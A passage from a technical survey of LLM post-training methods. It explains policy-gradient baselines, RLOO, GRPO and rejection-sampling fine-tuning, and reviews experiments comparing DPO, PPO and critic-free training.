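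A small example shows how much a baseline can help. Suppose a model picks answer A or B with equal probability, and its only parameter is the log-odds of A. The reward is 11 for A and 10 for B, so the true gradient of the expected reward is 0.25. Without a baseline, a single sample gives an estimate of 5.5 if the model picks A and −5 if it picks B. These average to 0.25, but each is far from it. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the reward makes both estimates exactly 0.25.

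### Baselines without a network

The proof allows any baseline that ignores the sampled response. PPO's critic at $\lambda=1$ is one choice, and an expensive one. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe two that need no parameters at all. The cheaper is the moving average of all the rewards so far in training. After $S$ steps it is

$$b_{\mathrm{MA}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}R(x^s,y^s).$$

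Using the same baseline reward for every prompt can make a mediocre answer to an easy prompt look good and an excellent answer to a hard prompt look bad.

Sampling $k$ responses to the same prompt gives a baseline that adjusts for difficulty. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each response with the average of the others:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

The model generates the responses independently, so the other rewards do not depend on response $i$, and the proof applies exactly. Ahmadian and colleagues compare this baseline to a critic without parameters that is re-estimated at every step. Generating several responses per prompt takes additional time.

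One could also subtract the mean of the whole group, $\bar R$. This baseline includes the response's own reward, which breaks the condition in the proof, but the damage is harmless. As Lambert shows,

$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{k-1}{k}\,A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}}.$$

With four samples, the mean-centered gradient points in the same direction as RLOO's but is three quarters as long. A learning rate one third higher makes up the difference.

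Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, starts from the group mean and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

It puts this advantage into PPO's clipped objective, summed over the tokens of each response $y_i$:

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\frac{m_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|}\Bigg],$$

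$$m_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group, $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of current to original token probability, as in PPO. On the first gradient step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing. On that step, GRPO is REINFORCE with a rescaled baseline, apart from the KL term and the division by length.

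RLOO and GRPO also treat the KL penalty differently. RLOO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing advantages, while GRPO adds it to the loss. Lambert notes that developers working on reasoning often turn the penalty off. In the earlier example with four 7-billion-parameter networks, removing the critic reduces memory from 252 GB to 140 GB. If a program checks the answers and there is no KL penalty, only the policy's 112 GB remain.

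### Treating a whole response as one action

Estimates that are correct on average are of little use if they are too noisy to learn from. Earlier researchers had run into this problem when they applied REINFORCE to text, where each step offers tens of thousands of possible tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that those failures came from starting with random or weak models, and that post-training starts with a stronger one.

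A pretrained and fine-tuned model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. Its samples are mostly sensible, and a gradient step is unlikely to ruin it. PPO's critic reduces noise in the gradient estimates but adds some bias, which is worthwhile when the noise is severe. Ahmadian and colleagues think the added bias isn't justified when the policy starts out this strong, and REINFORCE-style methods did better than PPO in their experiments.

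Their argument also relies on two features of text generation. The reward model scores only the finished response, and the next state is completely predictable because it is just the old text plus the new token. Choosing a response one token at a time is then equivalent to choosing one complete response from an enormous list. The problem becomes what reinforcement-learning researchers call a bandit, with one decision, one reward and no intermediate states whose value must be forecast.

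This description does not change the REINFORCE gradient. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update still weights every token equally. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely along with the rest. Over many samples this should average out, because solutions with the detour succeed no more often than solutions without it. A good critic could reduce the number of samples needed.

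So the main reason the critic can be dropped must be that the starting policy is strong. A Rubik's cube also has predictable moves and a single reward at the end, but a forecast of how far a position is from the solution is very useful there, because random moves almost never solve it. A language model that already solves a fair share of its training problems needs such a forecast much less, because it often earns the reward without one.

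Methods without a critic may also work because backpropagation itself helps assign credit, as Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*. They note that classical theory predicts these methods should fail to assign credit over long sequences. But attention connects each position in a transformer to earlier positions, so the gradient from a late token also passes through the internal states at earlier ones. They prove that in a simplified setting, where sampling is differentiable, this backward signal equals on average the gradient of expected future reward with respect to the state. In a real model, the gradient loses one of its paths because it can't pass through the sampling of a discrete token. Their bound on the resulting error at each step is proportional to the square root of the policy's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the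 next token, so it is small when the model is confident.

This would explain why a strong start matters so much. It is less clear that the result transfers to GRPO as people use it. Every token of a response has the same advantage, so the signal that flows back from later tokens mostly reflects how likely those tokens were and contains little information about which of them earned the reward.

### Long tasks with tools

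Ahmadian and colleagues worked with summaries and short dialogues, and trained their starting policies and reward models with a context of 512 tokens. Their assumptions hold less well when a model works as an agent, for example when it reads files, runs tests and searches the web to fix a bug.

The next state is no longer predictable, because the same command can return different output on different occasions. REINFORCE is still unbiased. In Lambert's derivation, the probabilities of the environment's responses drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the model's parameters. But luck now affects the reward. If a website is down during one attempt, the rewards from the other attempts in the group do not reflect the outage, so RLOO penalizes the model's tokens for the failure. A critic that reads the transcript could lower its reward forecast when the error message appears, so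 that the tokens after it are penalized much less.

Rewards may also arrive before the end of a response, for instance each time a test passes. If every token is given the total, later tokens get credit for rewards that came before them. Lambert describes the standard remedy, which is to weight each token only by the rewards that follow it. But the weights then vary from token to token again, and the response can no longer be treated as a single action. Ahmadian and colleagues list intermediate rewards among the cases they did not explore.

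The premise most likely to fail outright is that the model starts out strong. If a model completes a task once in a thousand attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. Longer attempts also make the gradient noisier, because it sums a term for every token the model wrote, and the variance of that sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Averaging over more attempts would reduce the noise, but each attempt may now take minutes or hours.

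### Training on the model's own successes

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses a program or a reward model to select the language model's good attempts, then trains the model on them with the ordinary next-token loss instead of a policy-gradient update. Several groups developed versions of this procedure.

In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues gave a 6-billion-parameter model about ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning for thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. Because failed problems add no training data, the loop stalls when the model stops solving new problems. Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed the model the correct answer to each problem it had failed, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and trained on the result as though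 the model had not seen the answer. On a test of common-sense questions, the final model scored 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to human preferences. The model writes $K$ responses to each prompt, then trains on the one that a reward model scores highest. Sampling, scoring and fine-tuning happen one after another, so only one network has to be in memory at a time, and hardware that can run supervised fine-tuning can also run RAFT.

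Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, ran a single round of sampling and training, which they named RFT, on school mathematics. They sampled 100 solutions per question and kept one correct solution for each distinct list of equations. Training on these solutions raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 35.9% to 41.7%. A 33-billion-parameter model did not improve. It solved the training questions correctly 89 times out of 100, but those solutions contained fewer than three distinct lists of equations per question, compared with more than five for the smaller model, so training on them taught it little.

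In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned several times on each batch of samples, raising the score threshold each time. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) simplified this method into ReST-EM, for problems with right and wrong answers.

| Method | Samples per prompt | Training data | Model that each round fine-tunes |
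|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | One, the model's most likely answer | Correct answers, including those written with a hint | The original model |
| RAFT | $K$ | The highest-scoring response | The current model |
| RFT | 100 in the main runs | Correct, distinct solutions plus the human-written ones | The pretrained model, once |
| ReST | Many | Responses above a rising threshold, plus human-written ones | The model from the previous round |
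| ReST-EM | Many | Correct answers | The original model |

Singh and colleagues restarted training from the original model in each round to limit drift. They report that this worked about as well on the training task as continuing from the previous round's model, and transferred much better to other tasks.

RAFT has no KL penalty by default (Dong and colleagues offer one as an option), but choosing the best of a few samples limits how far its target can move in one round. Rank the reference model's responses by reward, and let $u$ be the fraction that score below a given response. For a single sample, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ it has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence from the reference model comes to

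$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is 0.64 for $n=4$ and 3.6 for $n=100$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers quote as exact, is only an upper bound, and that the true divergence can be far lower when responses repeat. If a model has two equally likely answers, always choosing the better one gives a divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69, and drawing more samples cannot raise it further.

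The same thing happens with right-or-wrong rewards, because all correct answers tie. For a problem the model solves 10% of the time, picking the best of four gives a correct answer 34% of the time and a divergence of about 0.22, a third of what the formula gives. The bound applies to the distribution RAFT imitates, but the trained network can move further if it overfits the chosen responses. The divergence can also build up over repeated rounds.

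### Filtering as a policy gradient

Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that their filter is a policy gradient in disguise. Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $c$ of $k$ fresh samples are correct, the REINFORCE estimate without a baseline is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=\frac{c}{k}\cdot\Bigg[\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Bigg].$$

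A reward of zero deletes the wrong answers, just as a filter would. The expression in brackets is the gradient for ordinary supervised training on the correct ones. (STaR itself only approximates this, since it takes the model's most likely answer where the formula calls for a random sample.)

The factor $c/k$ is the fraction of samples that were correct. For a single prompt, it changes only the size of the step. Over many prompts, its effect depends on how the fine-tuning weights them. If the training set contains every correct sample with equal weight, a prompt with twice as many correct answers counts twice as much, and the total is the REINFORCE gradient times a constant. If each solved prompt counts equally, because the program averages over its correct samples or keeps just one, the factor disappears and hard prompts get more weight than under REINFORCE.

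Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what each choice maximizes. Let $p$ be the model's probability of answering a prompt correctly. REINFORCE climbs $p$ itself. Averaging over correct samples climbs approximately $\log p$, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\text{ correct}\big]=\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p}=\nabla_\theta\log p.$$

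GRPO approximately performs gradient ascent on $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Each update is a multiple of the same gradient, $\nabla_\theta p$. With many samples per prompt, the multiples are as follows.

| Quantity that training raises | Model right 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ (REINFORCE) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\log p$ (average over correct samples) | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ (GRPO) | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

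With only four samples, the 10 in the second row falls to 3.4, because two thirds of the groups contain no correct answer and contribute nothing. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives the same relation starting from reinforcement learning, showing that a step with 0/1 rewards moves the model toward its distribution over successful reasoning, weighted by the model's accuracy on the prompt.

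Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to plain $p$. A network flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would maximize all of them, though they can differ during training or when the network can improve on some prompts only by getting worse on others. They add that no choice of weights helps if neither the model nor its developers can produce a correct answer.

### One group of four answers

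Suppose a model answers a math problem four times and only the first answer is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The table shows the weight each method applies to each answer's $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$.

| Method | Calculation | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE without a baseline | Reward as it is | 1 | 0 |
| Rejection sampling | Keep the correct answer | 1 | 0 |
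| Moving average (0.6 so far, say) | Subtract 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Mean-centered | Subtract 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | Subtract the mean of the other three | 1 | −0.33 |
| GRPO | Subtract 0.25, divide by 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

In RLOO, the average reward of the other answers is 0 when scoring the correct answer and 1/3 when scoring a wrong one. GRPO's 0.433 is the standard deviation of the four rewards, $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}$. PPO is missing because its weights depend on the critic's forecasts and vary from token to token.

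In the last three rows, the correct answer's weight is three times that of a wrong one, with the opposite sign. For this group, mean-centering, RLOO and GRPO therefore give updates in the same direction and differ only in step size. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so its step size varies from group to group, which causes some of the biases that later variants of GRPO try to correct.

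If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the group's mean, so the mean-centered and RLOO weights are zero. GRPO's weights are zero too, because its numerator is zero and implementations add a small constant to the denominator. Apart from any effect of the KL penalty, the model learns nothing from such a group, even though generating it took as much compute as any other. With four samples, a problem that the model solves 10% or 90% of the time produces such a group in 66% of cases. A moving average of 0.6, by contrast, would still push four wrong answers down, each with a weight of −0.6.

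Rejection sampling also learns nothing from four wrong answers, but it trains on four right ones with full weight.

### The cost of dropped failures and old samples

On fresh samples, dropping failures loses nothing on average. REINFORCE without a baseline ignores wrong answers and RLOO penalizes them, but the baseline proof shows that both have the same expected gradient. Probabilities sum to one, so making correct answers more likely makes wrong answers less likely, even if they never appear in the training data.

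Training only on successes, without a baseline, makes the gradient noisier. If correct and wrong responses have gradients of similar size, the noise depends on the average squared weight, which is $p$ without a baseline and $p(1-p)$ when the baseline equals the model's accuracy. At 10% accuracy these are 0.1 and 0.09, so a baseline hardly helps, but at 90% they are 0.9 and 0.09, a tenfold difference. When a model already solves most of its problems, much of its rejection-sampling training is on groups like the one with four right answers, where the expected gradient is zero and the actual update pushes the model toward whichever phrasings it happened to produce. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, observed that training only on correct answers quickly reduces the policy's entropy, which leaves it with fewer new solutions to discover.

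Ahmadian and colleagues argue that keeping only the top response also makes RAFT sensitive to errors in a reward model's scores. If two summaries score 4.5 and 4.4, a small error can change which one RAFT trains on, but would barely change the weights RLOO gives them. They also note that RAFT generates $K$ samples and then uses only one.

The match with REINFORCE holds only while the samples come from the current policy, but most of these methods take many gradient steps on each batch. Singh and colleagues regard separating sampling from training as the main difference between their method and standard reinforcement learning, and as an advantage with large models, because sampling can run as a separate job. They also show that each round of exact optimization raises a lower bound on the log-probability of success, so training on somewhat old samples still makes progress.

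Where that progress ends depends on whether the samples come from the original model or the current one. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on the original model's correct samples pulls the policy toward the original model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 8% of the time, correct answer B 2% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise, and that training can adjust each answer's score separately. Apart from its size, the first step is the same with old or fresh samples, and it raises A's score four times as much as B's. Training on the old samples then settles at 80% A and 20% B, which preserves their original ratio. REINFORCE with a fresh batch at every step keeps raising the more common answer's score faster, so A ends up with more than 80% and the correct answers become less varied.

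Samples collected before training are also wasteful and out of date. A model that solves 10% of its problems at the start yields ten usable answers per hundred samples. Once training has raised its accuracy to 50%, sampling again would yield fifty. The old batch contains none of the new mistakes that the updated model makes, so training can't correct them until the next round of sampling.

Weighting old samples by PPO's probability ratio partly corrects for the change in the policy since they were generated. RAFT++, by Xiong and colleagues, adds this ratio and PPO's clipping to RAFT, but still trains only on the best answers and has no critic.

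## Experiments that compare direct preference optimization with PPO

The theory does not establish which method produces the better model in practice. The first experiments, in 2023, favored DPO, but in 2024 better-tuned versions of PPO outperformed it. Researchers have since tried to test the differences between the two methods separately, and using fresh samples from the model being trained now seems to matter more than the choice of loss.

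### The original tests

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In the first task, a GPT-2 model continued the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and labeled 150,000 preference pairs. Because the true reward was known, the researchers could plot each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence.

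DPO even beat a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores. This is surprising because both methods optimize the same KL-penalized objective, and PPO had access to the true reward. No policy can earn more reward at a given divergence than the exact optimum, so PPO must have fallen short of it, even though Rafailov and colleagues had normalized its rewards and tuned it beyond the library's defaults. The experiment is good evidence that DPO optimizes well, but it also suggests that this version of PPO was a weak baseline.

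The second task was summarizing Reddit posts with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, at which a model always picks the most likely next token. At high temperatures, PPO's summaries could become as bad as those of the original GPT-J, while DPO's got worse by less. On news articles, which were new to both models, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

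Human raters also compared the two directly and chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 54% of the time when instructed to favor concise summaries and 47% without that instruction, so a four-point lead under a GPT-4 judge is not very reliable. PPO's 57% also looks low compared with the result of Huang and colleagues, whose best PPO model later beat human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. They used a different base model and judge, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that PPO had room to improve.

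The third task, single-turn dialogue, had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model for the same dataset but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. As a rough substitute, they sampled 128 answers per question and used the one a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better with a single answer per question.

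### A stronger PPO

In 2024 Xu, Fu and colleagues, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tested larger models and put much more work into PPO. They start with an example in which there are only three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first response beats the second. If the trained policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

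$$\log\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big).$$

The DPO loss is zero whenever $b=0$ and $a$ is positive, so a policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 has zero loss even though 90% of its answers are a response absent from the data. PPO's objective rules this policy out because the KL penalty is infinite for a response the reference model never produces, and PPO would always give the first response instead.

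The example shows which policies the loss allows, but not which ones training would reach. Real language models give every response some probability, so the penalty is large rather than infinite. DPO also starts from the reference model rather than an arbitrary policy. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses. In a small-scale case of the likelihood displacement described earlier, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses rare.

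The next experiments compared the methods on real tasks and included iterative DPO. In this variant, the model writes new answers after each round of training, and a reward model or a set of program tests labels them for the next round.

| Task and measure | Before preference training | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
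| Safety, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory programming problems | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, competitive programming | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The dialogue and safety models had 7 billion parameters, and the programming models had 34 billion. On APPS, a model counts as solving a problem if at least one of its five programs is correct. On CodeContests, the model writes 1,000 programs and submits ten.

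PPO had a moderate advantage in dialogue. In GPT-4's evaluations, its answers beat DPO's 42% of the time and lost 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% of the time and lost 28%. On the safety task, iterative DPO was as safe as PPO, but its answers were much less helpful.

After one pass over the CodeContests programming data, the DPO model wrote meaningless code and solved none of the problems. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because PPO received test results for the programs it wrote itself, while DPO learned from a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset.

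Iterative DPO removes part of that difference but still left the model worse than before. On APPS, however, when the model had produced no correct program for a problem, Xu and colleagues used the dataset's solution as the chosen response, so those pairs again contained code that the model would be unlikely to write. PPO's gains also depended on model size. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 29.4% of the introductory problems after PPO, compared with 30.0% before training.

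### The algorithm and the data

Another set of 2024 experiments, for the Tulu 2.5 models, compared DPO and PPO using the same starting models and preference data. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher in reasoning, 2.9 higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) describes PPO's advantage in the Tulu experiments as slight.

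Changing the preference data had a larger effect than switching between DPO and PPO. Better data raised scores for instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. The best of the 14 preference datasets was a varied synthetic one with separate ratings for different aspects of each answer. Correctly identifying the better answer in each pair also mattered more than having two good answers.

In Xu and colleagues' safety experiments, DPO's results depended heavily on the training data. When they applied DPO to a model that had never trained on the safety dataset, only 55.4% of its answers were safe. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers first raised this to 71.8%. Dropping pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and dropping pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, though that last step made the model much less helpful. PPO reached 99.5% from the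 original model without any of these changes.

Better data mattered more than the algorithm in the Tulu experiments, but not in the safety experiments, where all the data changes together raised DPO's share of safe answers by about 40 points, while switching to PPO without those changes raised the share by about 44. DPO also seems to need well-chosen data more than PPO does, as expected, since it depends on a fixed set of pairs.

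### Old pairs or fresh samples

PPO and standard DPO differ in their loss and in the source of their training text, but either can be changed without the other. *Humanline* (2025) defines an offline GRPO that treats the chosen and rejected responses of an existing pair as a group of two. Most experiments instead run a DPO-style loss on newly sampled responses.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training using the IPO loss for both. An 11-billion-parameter model relabeled four public preference datasets in place of human judges. They trained the offline policies directly on these pairs. For the online policies, they first trained a preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label fresh samples. All the policies had 770 million parameters.

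The study compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy can often gain reward by moving further from it. Online training generally did better at the same divergence and reached higher peak performance on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summarization and helpfulness. Offline training was tuned more extensively, across three learning rates, three penalty strengths and two training lengths, while online training used one fixed configuration that earlier researchers had tuned for the summarization task.

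Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it covers a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. In random order, the pairs were hardly better than the ordinary offline data on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, Chatbot Arena, they closed much of the gap to online training. The policy seems to benefit from pairs that resemble what it would write at that point in training, but slight shuffling did no harm, so the pairs need not come from its latest version.

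The gap between offline and online policies remained with larger policies and with a loss closer to ordinary fine-tuning. The offline policies identified the preferred response in the dataset's pairs with 60% to 70% accuracy, compared with less than 50% for the online policies, yet the online policies generated better responses. A policy's accuracy on the pairs is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its responses. In later experiments by Swamy and colleagues with the DPO loss, online training also performed better.

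These were small models, and a simulated judge is more consistent than people are. A newer comparison, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used a more capable model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and directly varied the age of the training responses. The starting model wrote all the responses in the offline runs, while the current model wrote them at every step in the online runs. "Semi-online" runs updated the model that wrote the responses only once every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

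| Training method | Math500, correct answers | AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new writer every 100 steps | 58.9% | not run |
| DPO, new writer every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new writer every 5 steps | not run | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| Online GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Math500 is a set of mathematics problems, and a program checked the answers. AlpacaEval tests general instruction following, with GPT-4 as the judge and a correction for length. With the same loss, fresh samples added about five points on Math500 and thirty on AlpacaEval. Most of this gain remained when the samples were somewhat old, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' shuffling results. Using older samples is also convenient because sampling doesn't have to wait for every update.

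With fresh samples, neither DPO nor GRPO was clearly better. Their mathematics scores were within the margin of error. DPO led on AlpacaEval, but GRPO led on Arena-Hard, another test of instruction following, when GPT-4o was the judge. Unlike PPO, GRPO has no critic, so this experiment doesn't show how either method would compare with PPO. It does show that much of standard DPO's disadvantage comes from training offline.

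Two 2026 experiments outside ordinary chat favored online DPO over offline DPO. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, a paper on models that predict protein structures, gave both methods the same number of calls to a scoring program. It reports almost no difference at 100 calls. At 1,000 calls, online DPO's predictions averaged 0.71 for similarity to the target structure, on a scale up to 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every number of calls tested. The experiment covered one protein, with five random seeds.

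*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares DPO and GRPO on a much narrower task, adjusting sound through conversation. With a weak KL penalty, offline DPO often failed to follow the required output format, while GRPO always followed it, even with no penalty. Each badly formatted answer that GRPO sampled received a reward of −1, so training corrected the mistake as soon as it appeared.

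Fresh samples are less useful when a weaker judge labels them. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with online DPO did much worse when a 0.5-billion-parameter model judged its answers than when a dedicated reward model did.

### Which pairs are worth training on

Offline DPO may suffer because its pairs are old, so Tang and colleagues tried supplying better responses by sampling both sides of each pair from a policy that had finished online training. The new offline policy improved only slightly on its starting point and performed far worse than the policy that had generated its data. Pairs that resembled the starting model's own output worked better.

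DPO may learn mainly from the difference between two responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) develops this idea and shows that preference training can improve a model even when the chosen response is weak. Suppose two proofs are poor, but only one checks its final step. Fine-tuning on that proof would also teach the model its faults. DPO raises that proof's probability relative to the other's, so the effects of what they share largely cancel, and training mainly favors checking the final step.

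The same paper cites earlier work on "wrong-over-wrong" pairs, in which both answers are incorrect but one is closer to the truth. Training on these pairs improved performance on knowledge puzzles and biography writing. But the difference between the two answers has to be useful. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments showed that training on two very similar answers can push a model in an unwanted direction.

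The hypothesis helps explain why offline DPO can remain useful despite the evidence that fresh samples help. Good pairs need a reliable difference in quality, which is often easier to get than excellent answers. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies DPO to agents that research questions over many steps, where online training is expensive. The fine-tuned model makes several attempts at each task, and a stronger language model grades them. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gives four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. These pairs have a clear gap in quality and match the model's own output, at least at the start of training.

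### How much tuning each side received

The newest broad comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), covers about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models in one codebase. It has no PPO results, but it shows how unstable rankings of training methods can be. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% after training with a variant of GRPO, 54.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 49.1% after DPO. On the harder MATH problems, all the methods scored within about half a point of one another.

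The ranking of the offline methods also changed with model size. SimPO was the worst of them at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7%, and the best at 7 billion, with 85.8%. These results partly reflect formatting rather than mathematics. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when the answer had to follow the expected format and 62.9% when it did not.

Li also compared the original DPO with 19 variants and found none significantly better. This suggests that a new loss is unlikely to help much, but it does not rule out moderate gains. The original's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points over five runs. ORPO's average was 4.1 points higher, but that difference was not significant under the strict threshold used for 19 comparisons. Li used each method's published default settings, so tuning could change the ranking again.

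Settings can certainly decide a comparison that involves PPO. Xu and colleagues added three changes to a basic version, one after another:

| Version of PPO | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory problems | CodeContests, solved within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
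| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

Normalizing the advantages puts them on a common scale. Larger batches reduce the noise in each update. The moving reference model slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty does not keep the policy close to its original behavior for the whole run.

These changes made little difference in dialogue, where even basic PPO scored higher than DPO's 0.611. In programming, they reversed the result. Basic PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, compared with 34.2% for iterative DPO, but PPO with the changes beat iterative DPO by 10 points.

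Spangher and colleagues gave each of 17 algorithms the same computing budget so that the comparison would be fair. They ran more than 3,500 training runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, testing three values for each of three settings per algorithm. DPO and IPO were in the leading group, along with REINFORCE, GRPO and training on the best of several samples, but PPO was not. Their DPO collected new preferences during training, so the result does not show that offline DPO outperforms PPO. The judge was right only about 70% of the time, which makes small differences hard to trust.

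An equal tuning budget does not give PPO an equal chance to reach its best, because PPO has more settings that can go wrong. Spangher and colleagues varied three of them but not batch size, which was one of the settings that mattered in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Spangher and colleagues' result is still relevant to a team that can run only a limited search. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, write that getting the best from PPO takes effort and resources that open-source developers often lack. They also improved PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 by using DPO's implicit reward to score individual tokens, which shows that a standard PPO baseline can be well short of what the method can do.

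Experiments that compare DPO with PPO test particular implementations, so a win is stronger evidence when the losing method was tuned at least as much as the winner. By this standard, the evidence for training on fresh samples is stronger than the evidence for either algorithm, because Tang and colleagues searched many more settings for offline training and it still performed worse.

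## Experiments that compare training with and without a critic

In early experiments that trained models on human preferences, PPO's critic added computation without improving the results. The critic has since been more useful in mathematics and in training agents, mainly when each update uses few attempts or each attempt is long.

### Taking PPO apart

Ahmadian and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters on human preferences and removed PPO's components one at a time. They first varied $\lambda$, which sets how much PPO relies on the critic's predictions. A Llama model trained for dialogue reached the highest reward at $\lambda=1$ and less at each lower value they tried (0.95, 0.5 and 0). PPO therefore worked best when it used the critic only as a baseline.

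Clipping also made little difference. It took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and turning it off either left the reward unchanged or raised it slightly. Clipping had mattered much more in the original robot-control tests, where the policies started untrained. The fine-tuned Llama model, by contrast, already put about 60% of its probability on a single token after the first token of a response, and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000.

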